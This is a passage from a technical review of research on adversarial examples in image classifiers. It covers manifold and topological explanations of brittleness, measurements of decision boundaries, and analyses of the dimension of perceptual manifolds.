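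For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit on the average distance is about 0.10. Doubling it would mean cutting the error rate to roughly 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and their average distances were close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure. The network that passed the test of 20 million points seems to have fallen slightly short of the limit. Its average distance was 0.18, while an error rate of 1 in 10 million would allow about 0.23.

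Perfection is possible on this dataset. Gilmer and colleagues built a simpler network that squares its hidden values. After a suitable rotation z of the input, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1.

The network makes no errors on either sphere exactly when every coefficient αᵢ is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. It reached such a solution when trained on an unlimited supply of points, but with a million training points, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range. Its estimated error rate was still 10⁻¹¹ or lower. On a random point of the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker can undo this cancellation by moving the point along the sphere toward the axes with high coefficients. If one coefficient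 is 1.2, the sum is 1.2 where that axis meets the inner sphere, and the network places that point on the outer sphere.

In another run, they started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss kept falling, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

These two versions of the squaring network are strong evidence against the topological claim. They have the same design and the same data, and each separates a solid ellipsoid from everything outside it. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, so their decision regions have the same simple topology. Yet one version makes no errors on the spheres, while an attacker can easily find errors in the other, so topology can't explain the difference in brittleness.

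The sphere results are a less reliable guide to photographs. The spheres are only 0.3 apart, so even a perfect classifier has a decision boundary within 0.15 of at least half the data. An average distance of 0.18 is not small by that standard. It is more surprising that the network mislabels genuine data points at all. The theorem also applies only to data spread evenly over the sphere. Pal and colleagues calculated that a fairly robust classifier is possible in 100 dimensions if both classes are concentrated in small parts of a sphere.

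On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so a network with that error rate does not have to be so brittle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples on its own.

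### Attacks on and off the surface

The spheres have 499 directions along the surface and one off it, which is roughly the reverse of images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made data that look more like images but still lie on a known surface. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine all 784 pixels of the picture.

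The first attack was unrestricted and could change each pixel by up to 0.3. For every adversarial example, a search for the nearest picture of the same letter and typeface on the surface almost always returned the original picture. The perturbations therefore pointed almost straight off the surface. Random perturbations would too, since about 99.6% of their length would be perpendicular to a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

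Stutz and colleagues then attacked along the surface by adjusting the letter's position, shear, size and angle. Each altered picture kept its true label and could have appeared in the dataset. These attacks also produced errors, but the errors were much harder to obtain. The perturbations usually changed the pixels more than those of unrestricted attacks, and looked like changes to the letter instead of noise.

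In their most informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the networks made fewer errors on the test set, and attacks along the surface succeeded less often. The two rates moved closely together, so the researchers regard on-surface adversarial examples as ordinary errors. The success rate of unrestricted attacks barely changed. It may have had little room to change, since a budget of 0.3 is large for an undefended network, but the researchers reached the same conclusion on a dataset of faces, where they also measured the average size of the perturbations.

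On the letters, a network can become more accurate on the surface while remaining just as vulnerable off it, as the codimension argument suggests. The spheres don't separate these two problems, because fewer errors there should mean a greater distance to the nearest error, even if that distance grows slowly.

The experiments on the letters also test the dimpled manifold model's prediction that robustness lowers accuracy. Adversarial training did lower accuracy when the number of images was fixed, but with 1.5 to 2 times as many images it matched the accuracy of ordinary training. At least on this dataset, robustness required more data but not a permanent loss of accuracy.

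Because classifiers make errors on the data surface itself, off-manifold explanations cannot fully account for adversarial brittleness. Large codimension, random weights that training leaves in unused directions, and a decision boundary close to the data explain only what happens when an input leaves the surface. On the spheres and the letters, a defence that returned every input to the surface before classifying it would still fail on some inputs, even if it knew the surface exactly.

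These results are still consistent with a weaker form of the off-manifold accounts. On the letters, on-surface errors were harder to find, required larger changes and were tied to test error, whereas the puzzling adversarial examples involve tiny, noise-like changes that fool accurate networks. On the spheres, on-surface errors were easy to find, but the data had hundreds of intrinsic dimensions. If a class of photographs really has about 20, an attacker who stays on the surface has far fewer directions in which to change an image.

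In *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, Geyer, Bell and colleagues tested a remedy on a predefined manifold. Earlier work had shown that robust training aligns a network's gradients with the main directions in which the data vary. Geyer and colleagues imposed this alignment directly, and the networks became more robust to gradient-based attacks, as the boundary tilting account would predict. But these attacks can also fail because the gradients have become misleading, so attacks that don't use gradients would be a stronger test.

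More recent work has extended the distinction between on- and off-manifold attacks to other kinds of data, for which researchers had to estimate the surface. *GeoDetect* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that links images with text. Attacks moved its internal representations of images in directions in which those of unaltered images rarely vary, which agrees with the first finding of Stutz and colleagues. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) used a generative model to attack along the surface of tabular data, where altered entries have to remain consistent with one another. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) presents a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The noise is large in directions in which neighbouring data points differ and almost zero in the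 others, so the defence is suited to changes along the surface, whereas the usual pixel attacks mostly leave it.

### Generators that join separate pieces

A topological mismatch directly harms one type of defence. The defence uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic input. For each input it receives, the defence searches for the latent vector whose output is closest to that input, then classifies the output instead. This is meant to return a perturbed input to the data manifold. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, argue that the generator's outputs often form a different number of connected pieces from the data manifold.

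A continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set. Suppose the latent vectors fill one connected region, while the data consist of two separate pieces. A generator that covers both pieces must also produce points in the gap between them, because it maps a path between two latent vectors to an unbroken path between their outputs. Neither more training nor a larger network can prevent this. The argument uses only the number of pieces, so it would hold for data of any size, curvature or dimension.

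Real data are noisy, and common latent distributions such as the Gaussian have no sharp edge, so Jang and colleagues work with regions of high density, meaning all the points where the probability density is at least a threshold λ. In their first theorem, they prove that if the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, some threshold gives a region that contains the whole data manifold and never joins two classes. The gap between classes must exceed 2δ, where δ is the distance at which the noise density has dropped below that threshold.

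The second theorem relates this region to the generator's high-density region. Let the latent distribution be a mixture of n_Z Gaussians and let the data manifold have n_X pieces. According to the theorem, if n_Z is smaller than n_X, no continuous generator has a high-density region with the right number of pieces. The generator therefore readily produces some points that the real data almost never contain.

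The second theorem also needs a limit on the generator's slope, which its statement omits. For example, if noisy data on a line cluster around two points, a continuous generator can reproduce both clusters exactly by sending each percentile of a single Gaussian to the same percentile of the data. This generator is extremely steep between the clusters, which spreads the bridge so thinly that its density matches that of the nearly empty gap. The density on the bridge is the latent density divided by the slope, so for a standard Gaussian, a slope above 40 at its centre brings the density there below 0.01. A bridge is unavoidable when the data lie in truly separate pieces, but with noisy data, whether the generator puts too much density in the gap depends on how steep training makes it, which is a matter of geometry.

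Jang and colleagues tested this on three datasets in the plane: two interleaved half-circles, three spirals, and two concentric circles. They trained two kinds of reversible generator. The class-ignorant kind did not use the labels and had one fewer Gaussian than there were classes. The class-aware kind learned each class from its own Gaussian. At a density threshold of 0.01, the class-ignorant generators joined pieces that should have been separate, as the theorem predicts, while the class-aware ones generally kept them apart.

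To test the defence, they pushed points 0.2 off the curves at right angles and used the defence to pull them back. An ideal defence would return each point to its original position on the curve. The table gives the average distance by which the tested defence missed that position.

| Dataset | Class-ignorant generator | Class-aware generator |
|---|---|---|
| Half-circles | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
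| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

The class-ignorant defence left the points three to eight times as far from their starting positions as the attack had. The class-aware version reduced that distance to between 23% and 29% of the class-ignorant result, but on the spirals it still left the points farther from their starting positions than the attack had.

A false bridge defeats the defence in two ways. The search can stop on the bridge because the nearest point that the generator can produce is there. The classifier then receives a point unlike any in its training data and may misclassify it. The search can also cross the bridge and end on the wrong class, as it did in one of the runs that Jang and colleagues plotted. An attacker who knows where a bridge is can choose an input on it, which the defence passes on nearly unchanged because it finds an almost perfect match.

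This is the most direct evidence that topology matters for robustness, because the defence fails at points created by a mismatch in the number of pieces. But the class-aware generator also learns from the labels, and its search starts once on each class, whereas a class-ignorant search can fail just because it starts on the wrong curve. Jang and colleagues recognise bad starting points as a second cause of failure, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from removing bridges. In a further experiment, they gave the class-ignorant search as many starting points as there were curves and applied each defence to a deliberately overfitted classifier. The class-aware defence still gave decision boundaries that looked closer to the ideal, but they judged this by eye. All the data were two-dimensional.

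In a follow-up on MNIST, partly inspired by Jang and colleagues, *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020) added training terms to a generative defence to keep the digit classes apart in its latent space. The best version raised accuracy against projected gradient descent from 97.3% to 98.8%. But separating the classes did not help against an attack that searches the defence's own latent space. The original defence kept 44.4% accuracy, and the three versions with separated classes kept between 38.6% and 43.5%.

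Such an attacker doesn't need a false bridge, because even a generator with the right number of pieces leaves the classifier's errors on the surface in place. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that broke an earlier defence by searching the generator's own surface for the worst case. Morlock and Wang report that the latent-space attack they used had already cut the accuracy of another defence, Defense-GAN, to 3%. An ordinary image classifier has no generator and therefore no false bridges of this kind, so the theorem can explain why a defence fails but not why the classifier was brittle before the defence was added.

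## Measurements of trained image classifiers

Nobody knows the true shape of a class of photographs. But a trained classifier labels any image, so researchers can explore its decision regions with images they construct. They have tested whether these regions have holes or several pieces, and measured how close the boundary is to photographs, how sharply it bends and how widely each region spreads through image space.

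### Paths between images with the same label

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested whether a decision region is one piece or many. They took pairs of images that CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, assigns to the same class, and looked for a path between them along which the label never changes. Their algorithm starts with a straight line, which gradually blends one image into the other. If the label changes along this line, the algorithm moves the midpoint just far enough to give it the shared label, then does the same for each half of the path.

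Each of the three tests used 1,000 pairs of images. The first paired two ordinary photographs. The second paired a photograph with an adversarial example, such as a picture of another object altered until the network labeled it a puma. The third paired a photograph with random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair.

The result for adversarial examples matters most for the topological claim because, if networks were brittle due to disconnected decision regions, an adversarial image classified as a puma would often lie in a small piece cut off from the real pumas. The search for a path between them would then fail. The regions are still not convex. A straight line between two photographs with the same label stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but random blends of five or more photographs usually fell outside it.

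Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*. They looked for paths between images along which GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, keeps its confidence in the class above 99.9% (a loss below 0.001). A path with one bend was enough to join two real images. More bends were needed to join a real image of a golf ball to an image of a revolver that an attack had altered so that GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball.

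They also measured the highest loss along the straight line between the two images in each pair, using 5,000 pairs of each kind. It averaged 2.27 between two real images and 5.82 between a real image and an adversarial one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 10% and 0.3% for the class. But the adversarial pairs show different objects, which may explain much of the higher loss. For example, halfway between a golf ball and a revolver altered to be classified as a golf ball, the picture still contains a faint revolver.

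Vrabel and colleagues suspect that such connections are a general effect of high dimension and exist even in untrained networks. If so, finding a path is little evidence of what a network has learned.

Some networks can only have connected decision regions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) discusses conditions on a network's width and activation function that force every region to be connected. Salvatore and colleagues cite an argument by Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein that this restriction causes adversarial examples. This reverses the usual topological claim, because it attributes adversarial examples to regions that are too simple. But in thousands of dimensions a network can usually join distant parts of a class through thin corridors that stay far from the data, so a connected region need not have a boundary close to photographs unless one class encloses part of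 another.

### Filling loops

A path test cannot detect a hole, because a path inside a ring can join any two of its points. A loop around the hole, however, can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A region is simply connected if it is one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point within the region. A loop can shrink this way exactly when a disc-shaped surface inside the region can fill it.

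In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tried to build such surfaces. They took four images with the same predicted label and joined them in a loop, using the path-finding method of Fawzi and colleagues. They then blended the four images to make a surface across the loop and checked its labels at a grid of points. When a patch contained a wrong label, they split it into four and moved any wrongly labeled new corner back into the region.

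The procedure accepted a patch if every grid point had the right label, or if the patch was no more than half a grey level across and its four corners had the right label. One grey level is the distance between two images whose pixel values all differ by one step out of 255. A loop counted as unresolved if any patch still met neither condition after 14 rounds of splitting.

The researchers tested 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and filled all 6,000. Depending on the network, between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops needed no splitting. No loop needed more than ten rounds of splitting.

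The researchers also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in randomly initialised ones. The other 643 loops were unresolved and may or may not surround holes. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so the researchers subtracted each class's average score to get enough regions to test. With that adjustment, only 7% of the points on the initial surface had the right label, compared with 82% in the trained networks. Training therefore appears to make the loops easier to fill, although the adjustment makes the comparison less direct.

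Swaminathan and Akgün checked that the procedure can fail when it should by applying it to an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a ring in two coordinates and extended without limit in the other 3,070. The procedure left a loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was 0.5 grey levels or more, but wrongly accepted the loop when the radius was 0.25 or less.

A threshold of half a grey level corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.11 for CIFAR-sized images and 0.76 for ImageNet-sized ones. Shamir and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier with perturbations averaging only 0.149, so a patch accepted for its small size could contain a region of another class wider than a typical attack perturbation. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two of their surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches accepted for their size. At a finer threshold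 of an eighth of a grey level, they filled 118 of 121 loops and failed to repair the other three.

The loop test also detects only holes that a loop cannot slip off, just as a loop of string cannot slip off an endless pole. The hole in the artificial region was of this kind because it extended through all the remaining dimensions. An island of another class inside a decision region is more like a ball, which a loop can slip off, so the loop test would miss it. Path tests can detect such an island because it would be cut off from the rest of its own class, and those that started from adversarial examples found none. Neither test covers holes between these two extremes.

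### Counting regions along a line

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, followed the straight line between two random training images and counted the separate stretches over which a network's label stays the same. Two random CIFAR-10 images have different classes 90% of the time, so a network that labels its training images correctly must average at least 1.9 stretches. ResNet18, a common design, averaged about 3.3 after training. Before training it averaged 1.13, because it gave nearly every input the same label.

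Networks with fewer stretches also had a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. Across different learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of regularisation, the correlation was as high as 0.98. The pattern held when the team counted regions in slices of two to five dimensions. They did not measure adversarial robustness.

A region can produce a high count without having many pieces. For example, a line that crosses both arms of a horseshoe passes through one connected shape in two separate stretches. Li and colleagues make the same point about slices in general. Their counts therefore describe how the boundary winds between the images, which is mainly a matter of geometry.

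None of these tests found complicated topology in the decision regions of trained networks, although ordinary networks are brittle. A standard ResNet-50 has 0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, yet Swaminathan and Akgün filled every loop they tried in the decision regions of a ResNet-50. A robust network's regions can't be topologically simpler than a single piece with no holes. So if topology separates robust from brittle networks, either the brittle networks have features too small or too high-dimensional for these tests to detect, or the robust networks have more complicated regions.

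### Distance to the boundary in many directions

A region with simple topology can still have a boundary very close to photographs. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured in how many directions the boundary is close to an image. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one that also changed it and was perpendicular to all the previous ones.

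The experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two network designs, a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70-16. For each design, they compared a network with ordinary training to one with adversarial training. The search found 50 perpendicular directions for every image. The distances it found are upper limits, since a better search might find shorter perturbations.

The table covers the ResNet-50 networks and gives the share of the 100 images that were further than the stated L2 distance from the boundary. The shares come from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

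| L2 distance | Ordinary, direction 1 | Ordinary, direction 10 | Adversarially trained, direction 1 | Adversarially trained, direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

For 89 of the 100 images, the ordinary network's boundary was within 0.25 of the image even in the tenth direction. A perturbation of that length changes a typical pixel value by about one step out of 255. After adversarial training, the boundary was further away in every direction listed, and for most images a perturbation of length 1 in the tenth direction did not change the classification.

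A single flat boundary can't be this close in so many perpendicular directions. If it lies at distance r, and perpendicular directions reach it at distances d₁, d₂ and so on, then

(r/d₁)² + (r/d₂)² + … ≤ 1.

For a typical image in the ordinary network, d₁ is about 0.1 and the next nine distances are below 0.25. If r equals d₁, the sum is at least 2.4. The boundary must therefore bend, or the boundaries with several other classes must lie nearby, unless the search overestimated the shortest distance by more than 50%.

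Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions between the ones they had found. The average distance rose smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, and the boundary was only occasionally much further away. The averages exclude boundary points with pixel values outside the permitted range, so some cover only about 40% of the sampled directions in the ordinary network and 60% in the adversarially trained one.

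These findings contradict two older accounts. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples are isolated points, and Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them. An isolated point or a thin spike would be close to an image in very few directions rather than dozens. The path tests are also evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated.

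Brittleness means a short distance to the boundary, so distance alone does not explain it. Adversarial training is designed to push the boundary away from the training images, so an increase in distance is expected. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's architecture or its accuracy on unaltered images did, which is more informative because it weighs against explanations that blame depth or width alone.

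### Curvature near photographs

Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small networks, at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and many of the curved directions were the same from one image to the next.

Using 100 training images, they found 200 directions in which the boundary tended to curve. The component of an adversarial perturbation along these directions had 64% of the perturbation's length in one network and 60% in the other, compared with 25% for random perturbations and about 10% for the difference between two photographs. The networks were also more sensitive to random noise along the curved directions than to noise perpendicular to them. A straight line between two photographs with the same label mostly avoids these sensitive directions, which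 may be why it so often stays in one region.

ReLU networks have no curvature inside a linear region, so Paiton and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function. They examined ten directions for each of 50 images and counted curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away from it.

Near photographs, the ordinary network's boundary had negative curvature on average, as Fawzi and colleagues had also found. This means the boundary bulges towards the image. The bulge must be broad, because the boundary stays close to the image in dozens of directions. Some of the negative average may come from measuring curvature at the boundary point nearest the image. Tight positive curvature cannot occur there, because if the boundary curled around the image with a radius smaller than its distance from the image, another boundary point would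 be closer.

Fawzi and colleagues used the sign of the decision boundary's curvature to detect attacks. An adversarial example that has just crossed the boundary is on the other side of the bend, so the sign flips. With the best threshold, this test was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet on very small perturbations, but its accuracy fell as the perturbations grew.

In the networks that Paiton and colleagues examined, adversarial training flattened the decision boundary. The flattening was large in the subspaces spanned by the attack directions and much smaller in random subspaces, so measurements along random directions alone could underestimate it. The result supports the finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that adversarial training reduces curvature. It fits poorly with the dimpled manifold model, which predicts sharper bends, but the attack directions do not lie along the data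 surface, where the dimples should be.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier studies used incorrect formulas for curvature. They tested the formulas on spheres, whose curvature is 1 divided by the radius. One formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, was wrong by several orders of magnitude in some cases. As printed, it matches an older formula by Poole and colleagues except that it does not scale the gradient to length 1, which could be a misprint. One extra curvature value of zero would exactly account for the errors reported for Poole's formula, so its other values were correct. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier measurements may have been right for the cases studied.

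### The dimension of perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues attribute brittleness to the dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds, the sets of images that it assigns to each class with a probability above 0.9. To sample a manifold, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class, keeping every value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. They collect up to a million such images per class.

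They estimate dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main perpendicular directions:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Equal variance in two directions and none elsewhere gives a value of 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the value is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The other estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a number m with probability m^(−d), so the median ratio falls from 2 when d is 1 to 1.035 when d is 20. Because this method underestimates high dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

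For a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 and the nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500. For the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, they were about 10 and 20. Across 18 networks, both estimates fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150.

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, and more robust networks again had lower values. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the perceptual manifolds had almost the same dimension whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

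Most samples looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, samples from the classes with the lowest dimension sometimes looked like dogs, horses or deer. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until their perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as natural images. They argue that a set with nearly as many dimensions as image space fills most of that space, so every image is close to every class.

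### What the dimension estimates measure

These perceptual manifolds all have topological dimension 3,072. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if it assigns an image a probability of 0.95 for a class, it also assigns all sufficiently similar images a probability above 0.9. The manifold therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball around each such image, or around a nearby image if some pixel values are at 0 or 1. The topological dimension is the same for robust and brittle networks, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The two estimates instead measure how the sampled points spread out.

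A set can spread widely without filling the space. A CIFAR-10 network can assign a probability above 0.9 to at most one class for a given image, so its ten perceptual manifolds cannot overlap. On average, each fills at most a tenth of the cube of images, even when its participation ratio is close to the maximum.

The high values may also come from the starting points. A million images of pure noise have an expected participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. These ratios are below the full dimension only because the sample is finite. The ordinary networks had almost the same ratios, as they would if each search stopped after barely changing its starting image.

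Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far each search moved the original noise image, and they present this as separate support for their theory. The squared distance was close to zero for the perceptual manifolds with the highest dimension and about 600 for those with the lowest. But the distance and the dimension come from the same searches, so they aren't independent.

A simple model shows how closely the two are linked. The pixel values of CIFAR-sized noise have a total variance of 256. Suppose the searches add movements with a total variance T, spread evenly over k directions and unrelated to the noise. Ignoring sampling error and the limits on pixel values, the participation ratio is

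(256 + T)² / (256/12 + T/6 + T²/k).

With k = 100, this is about 3,071 for T = 1 and about 197 for T = 600. The participation ratio is therefore high after a short search. A longer search lowers it only if the movements favour some directions. If they spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, the ratio stays at 3,072 for any T. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain the low values for robust networks; the searches also tend to move images along a limited set of directions.

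Those directions are mostly not the ones in which photographs vary. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of the samples matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. A lower dimension therefore doesn't by itself mean that the images a network classifies as dogs have become more like real dogs.

Salvatore and colleagues also started the searches for the truck class from natural images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them. Starting from natural images makes the distances more relevant to attacks, but it also makes their link with robustness less surprising, because moving a photograph of a dog until a network confidently labels it a truck is a targeted attack. A network that resists such attacks will have a greater distance from these images to its truck manifold.

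The confidence threshold also complicates the comparison between networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on photographs, but robust ones average only 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 therefore leaves a typical photograph inside an ordinary network's perceptual manifold and outside a robust network's. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities lowers its confidence without changing any label or its robust accuracy, but its perceptual manifolds shrink and can become empty. Setting the threshold relative to each network's confidence on real photographs would make the comparison fairer.

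### An earlier estimate with the opposite trend

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated the effective dimension of the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a given class, using a method that did not depend on noise. They took a random flat slice of image space through a training image from another class and searched it for an image that the network would confidently assign to the target class. They repeated this with slices of different dimensions. If a slice needs about d* dimensions to meet the region reliably, the region's effective dimension is 3,072 − d*. Fort and Ganguli worked on both this study and the later one.

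For an ordinary ResNet20, every CIFAR-10 class had an effective dimension above 3,000, so the high values in the later study do not come only from starting at noise. But a high value does not mean the region is close to the photographs. If the boundary is a flat plane and inputs are unbounded, almost any random line eventually crosses it, so the effective dimension is nearly 3,072 whether the boundary is 0.3 or 30 from the photographs.

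Fort and colleagues also reported the opposite trend, in which better and more robust networks had perceptual manifolds of higher dimension. They measured robustness to corrupted data, whereas Salvatore and colleagues measured robustness to deliberate attacks, so both trends could be correct. Still, the conflict makes it hard to treat high dimension as harmful in general. Applying both methods to the same 18 networks would show whether the trends differ because of the type of robustness or how each study defines dimension.

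### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a model in which the perceptual manifold is a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. Its centre is a random point of the cube, and R is the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second term is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough in its own d directions. With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance in the simulation fell from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension.

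The formula implies that a set confined to a few dimensions must be far from most random images, but a set with many dimensions can be far from them too. A ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions has an expected squared distance of about 468. For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, the expected squared distance is at least about 509, however wide the ellipsoid is. Most of the fall in the simulation therefore depends on the large radii.

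The radii are too large. An ellipsoid with 3,072 radii spread evenly between 6 and 30 has about 10^275 times the volume of the cube that should contain it. The model's distances are also longer than those in real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the ordinary ResNet-50 in the study by Paiton and colleagues has a boundary within 0.25 of nearly every test image.

Volume better explains why random noise images lie so close to a region. Shafahi and colleagues use a concentration argument, which implies that any region filling a tenth of the cube lies within about 1.5 of at least 99% of random images. The argument holds for regions of any shape and requires no estimate of dimension. It does not directly apply to photographs, because they make up a tiny and unusual part of the cube.

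### Correlation and cause

A network can be robust even if its perceptual manifolds have very high dimension. Suppose one class contains nearly black images, with every pixel value below 0.1, and the other contains nearly white images, with every value above 0.9. A classifier that compares the average brightness with 0.5 tolerates any change of less than 0.4 per pixel value, almost thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 limit on perturbations. If its confidence rises steeply at the cut-off, each perceptual manifold fills about half the cube, lies very close to most noise images, and has a participation ratio close to 3,072.

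Photographs are much harder to separate than black and white images, so robustness on CIFAR-10 might still require low-dimensional perceptual manifolds. The reason would have to be something specific to photographs, because high-dimensional geometry alone doesn't require them.

The trend across the 18 networks cannot settle the question either, because none of them was trained to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. Adversarial training pushes boundaries away from photographs. If it also pushes them away from noise, the searches become longer and the estimated dimension can fall as a side effect.

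One network in the study had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, compared with 0% for the ordinary WideResNet. The more robust network still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs, its lowest-dimensional class. Robustness can therefore improve greatly while the estimated dimension remains more than a hundred times that of natural images.

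## The topology of activations under attack

Path and loop tests examine a network's answers, but a topological cause of brittleness could also lie in its activations, the numbers that its units output for each input. By 2023, Ballester and colleagues had counted more topological studies of activations and internal representations than of any other aspect of neural networks. Studies of attacked inputs apply persistent homology either to the cloud of activation vectors that many inputs produce or to the weighted graph of units that a single input activates.

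### A cloud of inputs and a graph of one input

Researchers build a cloud by passing many inputs through a network and recording one layer's activations for each. Every input becomes a point with one coordinate per unit. Suppose a layer has two units and four inputs land on the corners of a square with sides of length 1. When the joining distance r reaches 1, the four pieces merge into one and a loop appears. The loop lasts until r reaches √2 (about 1.41), when the diagonals fill it in.

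If other inputs produce activations twice as large, the pieces merge at 2 and the loop lasts from 2 to 2.83. If the activations land on the corners of a 1 × 3 rectangle, the pieces merge at 1, 1 and 3, and the loop lasts only from 3 to 3.16. Persistent homology distinguishes all three clouds, although they differ only by stretching.

Each unit is a node in a graph, and the edge between two units has weight |w·h|, where w is the strength of the connection and h is the activation of the earlier unit. Analysts add the edges from heaviest to lightest and record when separate pieces appear and merge. The table describes a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden ReLU units h₁ and h₂, one output and no biases.

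| Edge | Connection strength | Edge weight for input (2, 1) | Edge weight for input (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| h₁ to output | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| h₂ to output | −0.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

For the input (2, 1), the output is 5 − 2 = 3. The first piece appears at weight 5, a second piece (x₂ and h₂) appears at 3, and the two merge at 2. For (2, 4), the output is −1.5 and every new edge touches the existing piece, so no second piece appears. An attack that moved the input from (2, 4) to (2, 1) would flip the sign of the output and add a piece to the record. The complete graph is the same for both inputs, with one piece and one loop, and only the edge weights differ. Doubling an input would double all its edge weights.

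### Activation graphs of image classifiers

In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) used such graphs to tell attacked MNIST digits from unaltered ones with 98% accuracy. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.

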